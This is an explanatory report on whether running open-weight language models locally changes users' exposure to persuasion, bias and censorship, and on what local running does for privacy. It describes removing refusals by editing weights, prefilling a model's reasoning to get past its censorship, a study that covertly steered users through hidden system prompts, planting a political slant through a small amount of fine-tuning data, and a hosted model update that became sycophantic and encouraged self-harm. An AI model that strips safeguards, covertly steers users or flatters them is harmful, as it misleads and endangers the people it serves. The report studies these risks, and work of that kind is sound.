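# Do locally run AI models change users' exposure to persuasion and bias?

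## What running a model on your own computer changes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Most people use one over the internet. Oberoi (2026), in *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC*, describes how this usually works: the user's device sends the prompt to a server, which processes it and sends back a response. This is called a hosted model. Some developers also publish models as files, which anyone with a good enough computer can download and then run at home, even offline. A model run this way is called a local model, and many people choose one for privacy or for control over the tool.

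Running a model locally moves the conversation onto the user's own computer, but it is harder to say whether it also changes how the conversation affects the user. A chatbot can change someone's mind, favor one political side or steer a purchase. Some of the means for doing this are in the downloaded file, and others belong to the company that would otherwise host the model.

### What the file contains

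The file consists almost entirely of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. A model that runs on a laptop has billions of them. The software splits the text it is given into tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The file contains no written rules or opinions, so if a model tends to favour one side of an argument, that tendency is spread across the weights and a user can't find it by opening the file.

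Developers first train a model to predict the next token across huge collections of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and many of the attitudes common in that text. Post-training, which often uses sample answers and rewards for preferred replies, then gives the model its manner, values and refusals. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on a smaller set of examples. This step is called fine-tuning, and it is one of the ways hobbyists make versions that no longer refuse requests.

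An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, and lists a few, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Such releases are exceptions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the formal definition of open source and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Someone who downloads a popular model can therefore run and alter it, but usually cannot check what text it was trained on.

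Whether a model fits on a home computer depends on its size. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. At that precision, a model with 14 billion weights needs about 28GB of memory, more than many laptops have. Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights to lower precision, which can make it somewhat less accurate. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) used a quantised 14-billion-weight model that took up 9GB, or about five bits per weight, and a 4-billion-weight model that took up less than 3GB. Their test computer had 16GB of memory.

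A current example is Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released on 20 November 2026. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), it has 26.4 billion weights and needs about 20GB of memory. The company's researchers ran it offline on a MacBook Pro aboard a plane, and within minutes it had written a playable flight simulator. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, notes that the company trained most of the weights in a 4-bit format from the start, so users lose nothing by converting them later.

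To run such a file, a user needs an engine that does the arithmetic, such as the free program llama.cpp, and usually an application around it, such as LM Studio or Ollama. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini* page offers the model as a 20GB download that starts with one typed command on a Mac with at least 32GB of memory. This is simple enough for someone who already knows which model they want. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, lists what the user must otherwise work out: which models fit the hardware, which quantised version to take, and which engine supports it. Users of a hosted chatbot don't have to set up this software or make these choices.

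The application may also pass the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. It might tell the model to answer briefly or to recommend the company's own products. On a hosted service, the provider writes the system prompt and users often never see it. Users who run a model on their own computer can write it, change it or leave it empty.

### How far laptop models trail the hosted leaders

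The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by counting the days since a publicly available hosted model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months as of May 2026, and six to seven months for cyber skills.

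However, few people could run those models at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, about forty times as many as Inkling 2 Mini. Even at four bits each, the weights would take up roughly 550GB.

The gap is much wider for a model that does fit on a laptop. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026), while the hosted leader scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Most people do not pay for the leader, so a cheap hosted model may be the better comparison. GPT-6 Luna scored 28 and costs about a quarter as much per task as Inkling 2 Mini does when Thinking Machines hosts it.

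That gap is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models fitting on a single top-end gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the lag in real use may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The estimate is more than a year old, and the choice of test matters a good deal. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026 to rely mostly on private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best hosted one grew from 3 points to 12.

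None of the nine tests in the index directly measures how persuasive a model is or how evenly it handles political questions. A laptop model that writes worse code than Claude Fable 5.2 could still be just as slanted.

### Persuasion, bias and value drift

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them. It is not necessarily wrong. Suppose a woman who plans to drive to her new job asks a chatbot about parking. The chatbot compares the cost of a year of driving with a year of train fares, and she buys a rail pass.

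Now suppose the rail company pays for every pass sold this way, and the chatbot leaves out a free bus that stops at the end of her street. This is misaligned persuasion, which is influence that serves the aims of the model, its maker or a third party against the user's own interests. She might read nearly the same sentences in both cases, and all of them might be true. The difference is whose interests the chatbot serves when it chooses what to mention, which is hard to judge from the conversation alone.

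Bias is a consistent tilt in a model's answers, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a student asks for the arguments for and against rent control and gets four good arguments for it and one weak argument against it. A single answer like that could be chance, but if the same thing happens however the question is worded, and to other students too, the model has a political lean. Bias doesn't always persuade, since the student may notice it or not care.

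Value drift can mean a change over time in either a model's expressed values or its user's values. In the first case, a jealous husband who asks whether to read his wife's messages might get a no in January and, after an update, "it depends" in June. In the second, someone who takes career advice from a chatbot every week for a year may come to care more about salary and less about free evenings, because the answers kept giving salary more weight. A user's values could drift this way even if the model never changed.

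### Who controls each channel

A model can influence its user through several channels, and running it on your own computer changes who controls some of them. In the table, "provider" means the company that runs the hosted service, which is often but not always the company that made the model.

| Channel | How it can influence the user | Who controls it when the model is hosted | Who controls it when the model is local |
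|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the facts, assumptions and attitudes the model starts from | The model's maker | The model's maker; the user receives the result |
| Post-training | Sets tone, values, refusals and readiness to agree | The maker, and the provider if it trains further | The maker, then anyone who fine-tunes the weights, including the user |
| System prompt | Tells the model what to stress, avoid or recommend | The provider, often out of the user's sight | The user, though the application may supply a default |
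| Filters | Block or replace certain questions and answers | The provider | The user; usually there are none unless the user adds them |
| Advertising | Puts paid suggestions in or beside answers | The provider and its advertisers | Normally absent; the application's developer could add it |
| Memory | Fits answers to what the user said in earlier sessions | The provider, with whatever switches it offers the user | The user, through the application's settings |
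| Silent updates | Change how the model answers without notice | The provider | The user, who keeps the same weights until replacing the file |
| Web search | Decides which outside pages the model draws on | The provider and its search partner | The user decides whether to connect it; the search company still ranks the pages |

A downloaded model's weights already carry the effects of its training data and post-training. Fine-tuning can change those effects, but it takes examples, computing time and some knowledge of how to do it. If a user downloads a version that someone else fine-tuned, another party has also shaped the model.

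The other channels belong to the service layer, which is everything a provider adds around the weights, and running a model locally does give users more control over this layer. Raffel complains that providers frequently retire model versions people depend on, and that users generally cannot see how a hosted model handles context from one session to the next. Neither problem arises when users keep the model on their own disk and run it in an application whose settings they can inspect. But users who never look at the system prompt still rely on whoever wrote the default, who is now the developer of a free application or the person who packaged the download.

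In practice, running a model locally may change the user's control least when the model uses web search, particularly if the model is small. Thinking Machines reports that how many facts a model stores depends mostly on its total number of weights, and that Inkling 2 Mini compensates for storing fewer by using search and tools. So a laptop model that answers well on current affairs may be relying on pages that strangers wrote and a search company ranked. Its owner can disconnect the search, but the answers will be worse.

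### What local running does for privacy, and where that stops

Running a model locally has a clear privacy benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 205 sessions in Ollama on an isolated network, monitored outgoing traffic, and saw no external connection attempts from the sessions. In the matching test of LM Studio, they saw no prompts leave the machine.

Companies can train models on hosted conversations. Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, warns that users' personal stories may be "cooked into some of the models" and later reach other people in fragments, according to FlowingData's summary of a guide to local models by Grace Huckins in MIT Technology Review. A provider that never receives a conversation cannot train on it or use it to work out what the user fears or might buy.

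Running a model locally protects what would otherwise pass between the user and the provider. If the model searches the web, though, the search engine's operator receives the search terms. Ibrahim and colleagues set out to measure what software on the computer does with the text that stays there. They put unique random codes into prompts, ran four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion weights, and then looked for the codes in places where no trace of the prompt should have remained. They divided the problem into four boundaries, each a point where confidentiality can fail.

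They found no failures in the first step, loading the model file. The software rejected every deliberately malformed file, and a 24-hour automated test with more than 12 million runs produced no crashes. These results suggest that the software safely handles broken or booby-trapped files of the kinds tested. The tests would not detect a slant in the model's weights, because a well-formed file with slanted weights would load normally.

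The second boundary is working memory, where prompts remained after the model had processed them. The researchers recovered 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt after each request. When twelve users took turns on the same running program, text from eleven of them was still in memory at the end. A patch that wiped some of the leftover text reduced the recoverable amount by 69%, but text from eleven of the twelve users remained. Moving part of the computation to a graphics card did not remove the traces, but closing the program did, at least from the areas of memory the researchers examined. For someone alone at a laptop, the risk is mainly that other software running under the same account could read the text, and it lasts about as long as the program stays open.

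Whether prompts stay on disk, the third boundary, depends on the application. By default, the tested version of LM Studio wrote prompts in plain text to a log, and the researchers could still read them days later. After they turned off the relevant setting and restarted the program, they found no more. They found no such copies for Ollama. These results apply to one version of each program, and either developer could change the defaults. They suggest that people who run models locally for privacy should check the logging settings, since someone with access to a shared or stolen laptop could read a log much more easily than the contents of memory.

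The fourth boundary separates people who share a running model, as a family or small office might. When llama.cpp's optional feature for saving conversations was switched on, one authorised user could restore another's saved conversation in all 200 trials. In 126 of them, the model then repeated the other person's secret in its reply. The researchers reported the flaws they found to the software's maintainers. None of this affects someone who is the only user of a machine that accepts no outside connections.

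Some computers running local models can be reached from the open internet. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 public addresses where a copy of Ollama could be contacted, and another 1,221 for llama.cpp. Some owners may have wanted this, for instance to use a home computer's model from a phone. The researchers collected only the technical details available at these addresses and retrieved no conversations, so they could not tell how many of the machines hold anything private.

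## Three views of what local running protects against

People mostly agree about the privacy benefit of local models, but there are three common views on how conversations with these models affect users.

On the control view, running a model locally reduces the user's exposure to persuasion and bias, because no company can quietly rewrite the instructions, insert advertising or swap the model. On the data-only view, it protects the user's data and little else, because the biases learned in training are in every copy of the weights. On the lost-safeguards view, running locally increases exposure, because the user loses the provider's protections.

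Few people with these views set out to answer this exact question. Most were writing about the power of technology companies, censorship or terrorism, and applying their arguments to a chatbot's effect on its own user requires an extra inference.

### The control view

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), makes the fullest case for local control in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025). Stanley begins with George Orwell's remark that tanks favour despots, because they are complex and expensive to make, while muskets and rifles favour democracy. For Stanley, the worst outcome is a world where one company or a handful of companies control the language models everyone uses. Those companies could choose which biases to correct and add new ones that users would struggle to notice, much as China's government filters what its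 citizens can read online, only more subtly. If people could run good models on their own hardware, Stanley argues, "AI titans" could no longer engage in "gatekeeping, censorship, and privacy invasion".

This worry is about influence on users, and it applies even if a company has no political aims of its own. Stanley points out that big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* gives this some support, since it found that leading models were less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. But the models came from five companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, which have both published weights. If the reluctance is in a model's weights, people who download the model get the reluctance too.

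Philipp Emanuel Weidmann objects more to the limits companies openly set on their models than to anything they might do in secret. He developed Heretic, a free program that edits a model's weights to remove the internal signal linked to refusal. The result, called an abliterated model, is one kind of uncensored model (a version that refuses few or no requests). In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by Huo Jingnan of NPR, Weidmann complains of a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable" and says this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

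Weidmann mainly discusses what people may ask for. This bears on persuasion only if a company that decides what its model won't discuss also affects what its users come to think. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann take up this point in the Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026). They worry that the mechanisms meant to protect people from misinformation can also serve as censorship, and that whoever decides what models may say gains influence over what a society reads.

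According to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, called the filters on hosted models "paternalistic" and compared a model restricted for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to set their own safety standards. In mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025), the concern is instead that a civic technology group that builds on a closed model depends on a black box whose owner can raise the price or withdraw it.

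Colin Raffel wants people to move from the large providers to local models, which would give them more control over the models and more visibility into how they work. In his plan, each person would also own a model trained to reproduce their writing style and tastes, such as a "Colin model" for himself. Hosted services already approximate this by tracking and summarising a user's past conversations. With a local model, the user would hold the profile of their style and tastes, and a company couldn't use it to work out how best to persuade them.

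Raffel's own motive is mostly economic, because anyone who wanted the Colin model would have to work with him. A model trained on its owner's preferences might also agree with its owner too readily, so an owner who escaped a company's bias could have their own biases reinforced.

Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face told MIT Technology Review that "technology means power" and that whoever owns the technology also owns the power (quoted in FlowingData). She sees this as a reason for states, organisations and even individuals to run their own models. *How to run an LLM on your laptop* (Willison, 2025) quotes an extreme example from the same article. Simon Willison keeps a couple of models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses, and no company can take those copies away.

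In steps, the argument for the control view is:

1. A company that hosts a model can change its instructions, filters, advertising or weights without the user noticing.
2. Some companies will use this power to steer their users, or a government will press them to.
3. When someone runs a model locally, no company has this power over that copy.
4. Any leanings already in the file are small, or users can find and remove them.

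Therefore, running a model locally reduces the user's exposure to persuasion and bias.

Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute as long as the user controls the application. People who hold the lost-safeguards view mostly attack premise 2. They accept that the host has this power but think it protects users more than it steers them.

People who hold the data-only view reject premise 4, and Stanley is unsure of it. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Stanley argues that open models give researchers a better chance of discovering bias and censorship, and cites the search company Perplexity, which fine-tuned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove government-mandated censorship. But Stanley says it isn't clear how thorough such "de-programming" is. If a developer removed disfavoured material before training began, there may be nothing for fine-tuning to uncover. Stanley responds that outsiders can't even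 attempt de-programming with a closed model.

The claim that local running spreads power also has limits. Raffel notes that wealthy companies, many of them Chinese, train the best open-weight models, and worries that they will stop giving them away as costs rise. Distribution is concentrated too. Hugging Face runs a huge library of downloadable models, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has bought the company.

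Most people may never run a model at home. In *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025), Stanley quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging service Signal, as saying that "people don't want to run their own servers". Anyone can run an email server, but most people use Gmail or one of a few other services because it is easier. Stanley still thinks the option matters as an escape valve. If it works that way, local models could slightly restrain hosted providers, even for people who never download one, because a company that steered its users too obviously would risk losing them.

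### The data-only view

*The Bias Lives in the Weights*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, states the data-only view most plainly. Its author, who manages engineering teams, responds to the common advice to escape a company's bias by running an open-weight model at home: "That handles hosting. The training problem stays."

The author's main example is a 90-minute argument with a hosted model. Asked about users' complaints, the model presented four endorsements of its maker's products as independent, though all four came from the maker's paying customers. Each time the author pointed out a slant, the model acknowledged it and then produced a milder one. The author blames training, but the provider's system prompt could also be the cause. Separating the two would require running the same weights without the provider's instructions, which is only possible when the weights are public.

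Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that post-training changes the same weights that encode a model's knowledge and skills. The result is a different model, not a neutral core with a removable safety filter. Even the version from before post-training isn't neutral, because it already reflects the norms and omissions of the text it was trained on.

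If Lin is right, removing a model's refusals produces another model with its own leanings, rather than revealing what the original "really" thinks. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News made a similar distinction in a discussion of Heretic, writing that "Censorship and bias are different problems" and doubting that running Elon Musk's Grok through the tool would change the model's slant. Heretic is designed to remove a model's refusal to discuss a strike, for example, rather than a tendency to always side with the employer.

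*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of political refusals in models from China and elsewhere, notes that a rule in a provider's serving software applies only to that provider's service, while a restriction in the weights is carried into every copy and every fine-tuned version. Restrictions in the weights can therefore extend a government's influence beyond the companies within its borders. A student in Lisbon could download a Chinese model, run it offline, and still encounter limits that a regulator in Beijing asked for. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effects of the serving software from those of the weights, although they also found the political pattern of refusals among open-weight models.

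Companies also make such choices. When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted to remove this bias. Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought the company was trying to please the American right. Whatever its motive, Meta decided what counted as balanced, and everyone who downloaded the model received the result.

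The argument for the data-only view is:

1. Training puts leanings into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.
2. Every copy of a model contains those weights.
3. Most of a model's influence on its user comes from those leanings, and little comes from what a provider adds.
4. Few users can or will change them.

Therefore, running a model locally changes who can see the conversation but does little to change its effect on the user.

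Almost everyone accepts the first two premises. Defenders of local control deny premise 3, and they have a point. In the rail-pass example, the slant may be entirely in the system prompt, which a user who downloads the model doesn't get. Lin's own example also counts against a strong version of the data-only view. DeepSeek-R1's censorship is partly in the weights and partly in filters around the official app, and independent groups have edited the weights to reduce it. A person who runs R1 locally therefore escapes some of the censorship, so the data-only view has to be a claim about how much remains.

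Protecting data is also hard to separate from reducing influence. A provider that knows a user's income, fears and regrets is better able to persuade that user, so keeping that data on the user's device might weaken some persuasion even if the model itself is no less biased.

People who hold the lost-safeguards view have a different objection to premise 3. They agree that what the provider adds matters a lot, but they are thinking more of filters and monitoring than of advertising.

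### The lost-safeguards view

A company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, cut off a user, update its safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses them all over any downloaded copy. It proposes keeping only the most capable models closed, and for the rest it counts private local use and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights. Its case against open release therefore doesn't apply directly to a model that fits on a laptop, although the developer still loses those powers over each downloaded copy.

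*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of influence on ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluation then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, but it could not have done this for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A fault in those weights would have remained on every computer whose owner didn't replace the file.

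However, a believer in local control could argue that the update reached GPT-4o's users because OpenAI could change the model whenever it liked, and that people running a fixed copy of another model at home would have seen no change.

Casper's paper, whose co-authors include Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos, says that use without central control is key to the benefits of open-weight models, including wider research and the decentralisation of power. It also says that the same freedom makes the risks harder to manage.

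Samuel Hunter states the worry about influence most directly. Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that the way chatbots egg users on is more worrying than the information they give. Some abliterated models cheerfully congratulate a user on a plan for an attack. Hunter gives the hypothetical example of a person with no other social connection whom such a model starts to "take down a darker path". This person goes on to endanger others, but the model has also helped to change what they want.

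Much of what Hunter's centre says in public is about misuse, though. In April 2026 it showed uncensored models to members of Congress, who typed in questions about attacks and received detailed answers. NCITE (2026) described the danger as "bad actors" being able to misuse the tools. A model could be very dangerous because of what such people can get out of it, without changing anyone's mind.

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, is also talking about misuse. He told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior specialist at a leading lab, and that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. He said "everybody" can run a capable model for "great things and terrible things". His argument is about access, so it bears on persuasion only if some of the people who get these models are vulnerable to them, and it includes no estimate of how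 many are.

Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, connects the two concerns. Adam Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks how terrorists use technology. Most of the article is about models that help people plan violence, but Hadley is most concerned about people who radicalise themselves. A model that refuses to give such a person instructions might still talk them out of a hesitation or take their project seriously, and over a long exchange "small nudges compound". When an abliterated model (one altered to remove its refusals) runs on private hardware, there is no log of the conversation and no provider that could end it. Hadley still considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field, and asks developers to make refusals harder to remove rather than to stop publishing weights.

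The argument for the lost-safeguards view is:

1. Refusals, filters, monitoring and recalls stop some conversations that would otherwise harm the user.
2. Someone who runs a model locally loses the filters, monitoring and recalls, and can easily end up with a version that has lost its refusals too.
3. Some of the people in this position are easy to influence, and nothing at home replaces what they have lost.

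Therefore, running a model locally adds to the user's exposure.

Defenders of local control deny that premise 1 is true as a general rule. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion wrote that by "safety" large companies mean protecting their own interests, including by training models to favour certain political views. Hosted safeguards also fail. NPR notes that parents have accused hosted chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

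Premise 2 treats several separate losses as one. If training puts a model's leanings into its weights, it puts refusals there too, and an unaltered download keeps them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and focuses its concern on highly motivated malicious actors. On this account, a retired teacher who runs an ordinary model to help with letters loses monitoring and some filters but keeps the refusals.

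The teacher could still download an altered version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that one modification can give many people a model with compromised safeguards. They need no skill themselves, and some may have chosen the version for its speed or its writing without thinking about its refusals.

### What the disagreement turns on

The three views part on seven questions of fact.

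1. Where do a model's leanings reside? The more that comes from system prompts and filters, the more a user gains by running the model at home. The answer may differ from one model to the next, and even from one topic to the next within the same model.

2. What does modification change? Weidmann's tool is meant to remove refusals and leave the rest of the model alone. If it also makes a model more agreeable or alters its judgement, Hunter's worry extends to people who have no violent plans and only wanted fewer refusals.

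3. How strongly can a model influence its user? All three views assume that the effect is large enough to matter. It could be large for the best hosted models and much smaller for one that fits on a laptop, in which case moving to a weaker model would offer some protection by itself.

4. Do fixed weights help? A user who keeps the same file avoids bad updates and misses good ones. Fixed weights might also do nothing to stop the user's own values from drifting.

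5. How do people choose local models? The control view works best for someone who compares several models and reads the default system prompt. Someone who takes the most popular download has mostly exchanged one stranger's choices for another's.

6. What does monitoring prevent? A provider may detect a user in crisis, or notice that an update has made its model flatter everyone. It may also miss both, or act only when its own reputation is at stake. The lost-safeguards view depends on how often monitoring leads to help.

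7. Can users find and correct a lean? Stanley's case for open models relies on somebody being able to do this. A laboratory that can measure a slant across thousands of prompts is in a very different position from one person at a kitchen table, who sees one answer at a time and may already agree with it.

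## Which biases are in the model and which come from the company's service

A downloaded model keeps the biases in its weights but loses those that the company's service adds. Researchers have found clear examples of both kinds. The amount of bias in the weights varies widely between models, even between two from the same company.

### What disappears with the provider

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Their paper, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, uses the episode to illustrate how a company could steer millions of people by changing a chatbot's system prompt or its training. Neither change would affect a copy of the model that someone had already downloaded.

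Grok's users could easily see what was happening, but a service can also change a model's behavior less noticeably. Velez and colleagues set up a chatbot service using two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For some users, they added an instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users talked to the same models without the instruction. Whether the chatbot took a side therefore depended on an instruction that users never saw. The service also had another model check whether each inserted argument sounded forced. If an argument in the last paragraph of a reply failed, the service deleted that paragraph before the user could read it.

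The argument didn't fit the topic of many conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the people assigned to the slanted version had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in the service's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, and the share reached 60% by the end of the eight weeks. A provider can therefore influence what people talk about as well as what they hear, whereas a plain chat window on a home computer doesn't suggest topics.

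Advertising also depends on the service, because placing a paid suggestion in an answer requires either a server that receives the conversation or an application that fetches the ads. But a local model without ads could still favour its maker's products. In Tech Trenches' example, a hosted model presents paying customers' endorsements as independent. If training caused this, a downloaded copy would do the same.

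Providers also block some requests before they reach the model. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from state propaganda. Its controls included 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests, each put to the models in four different wordings. Moonshot's own interface to its Kimi K3 model rejected 55 of these 200 requests with an error message. Someone running the weights at home would not encounter that block.

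However, the block explains only part of Kimi K3's behaviour. The model wrote a post that kept the claim intact for 88% of the harmless requests and 24% of the China-critical ones. Even if it had complied with all 55 blocked requests, the China-critical figure would have risen to only about 52%. The rest of the gap must come from the weights or from a less visible part of the service, such as a system prompt.

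### What comes with the download

The most detailed study of a bias that remains after a model is downloaded concerns DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 96 sensitive topics from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions about these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. To exclude questions that any cautious model might decline, they dropped those that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left 10,030.

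Because the researchers selected the questions this way, the total doesn't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they asked the model 30 new questions on each topic. On 66 of the 96 topics, it censored all 30. Its lowest rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward.

Only 2.7% of the censored answers in the main collection were refusals. In the others, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. This kind of answer could influence users more than a refusal would, because they may be satisfied with it and not realise that they need to look elsewhere.

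R1 doesn't always skip the reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared its reasoning with its final answers on 99 frequently censored topics and found, for nearly all of them, more words related to the question in the reasoning than in the answer. A user who reads only the answer would miss what the model left out of it.

The restriction also varies by language and task. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, but 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. It censored nothing when asked to summarise or translate sensitive articles. When they started the model's reasoning for it, using the phrase it normally begins with, R1 gave full answers to 97.9% of the questions. Local users can do the same because they control all the text that the model continues.

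Few people can run R1 at home, though, because it has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, a method called distillation. These are much more practical for a home computer, and they lost nearly all of the censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that they refused or gave stock answers to only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same 10,030 questions. Later work sometimes describes the study as showing that R1's censorship carries over to its distilled models, which is mostly untrue of the ones DeepSeek released.

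Distillation can pass censorship on to a smaller model. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and used it to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and some questions on other sensitive topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. With only ten stock answers, it censored 82% of the Taiwan questions. This suggests that DeepSeek's own distillation data contained few censored answers. It also means that a developer could give a small model a strong slant on one subject without affecting the scores that people use to choose models.

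Low censorship rates can also be misleading, because they count refusals and stock answers but can miss fluent false answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, frequently produce falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official "information guidance", which aims to shape public opinion as well as to suppress particular facts. The agency warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing that it uses a Chinese model. The same could happen with a local application that offers a Chinese model under its own brand name.

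Some of this slant may not be deliberate. Liu and colleagues note that training text includes state-controlled media, which can make a model give more favourable descriptions of the institutions and leaders those media promote. Stereotypes about gender and race often come from training text too, so a downloaded model will probably have them unless its maker has trained them out.

### Open and hosted models side by side

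If most bias came from the company's service, open-weight models should show much less bias than hosted ones. A few studies have tested both, mainly on Chinese politics, where restrictions are relatively easy to recognise.

Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four models from Chinese companies refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented places. In one example, Kimi drew up a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the request was set in China and pointed to official channels instead.

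The Chinese models also refused requests to help organise people more often (59.7%) than requests to help express an opinion (32.6%). This held even when the purpose was to support the government. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts refusals in English would therefore miss much of this avoidance.

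The study also included two open-weight models small enough for a laptop, Llama-3.1-8B from the United States and Qwen2.5-7B from China. Together they refused 36.8% of the requests set in China and 22.2% of those set abroad. This gap of about 15 points is much smaller than the 62-point gap for the four Chinese models. The provider's service may not explain the difference, because the two small models are also older and much less capable, and one of them is American. Liu and colleagues also counted a block by the provider's platform as a refusal, which is another reason their results don't show how much the weights and the service each contribute.

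The table shows, for some of the models Quelle and colleagues tested, how often the model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmless political claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |
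| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |

Results for the open-weight models Gemma, Llama, GLM and DeepSeek V4 Pro range from no difference to a drop of 55 points. GLM, which is Chinese, had a smaller drop than the hosted American model GPT-5.6 Sol. But the researchers reached every model through an online service and say they cannot distinguish training from filtering. The test also measures willingness to write a post, which may differ from what a model tells someone who asks what happened.

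*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports similar variation among 17 models asked ten questions about Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B passed nine in each language and the hosted GPT-5.2 passed all ten, while Qwen 2.5 72B, also open-weight, passed three in Chinese and two in English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so a model that tried to stay neutral would fail.

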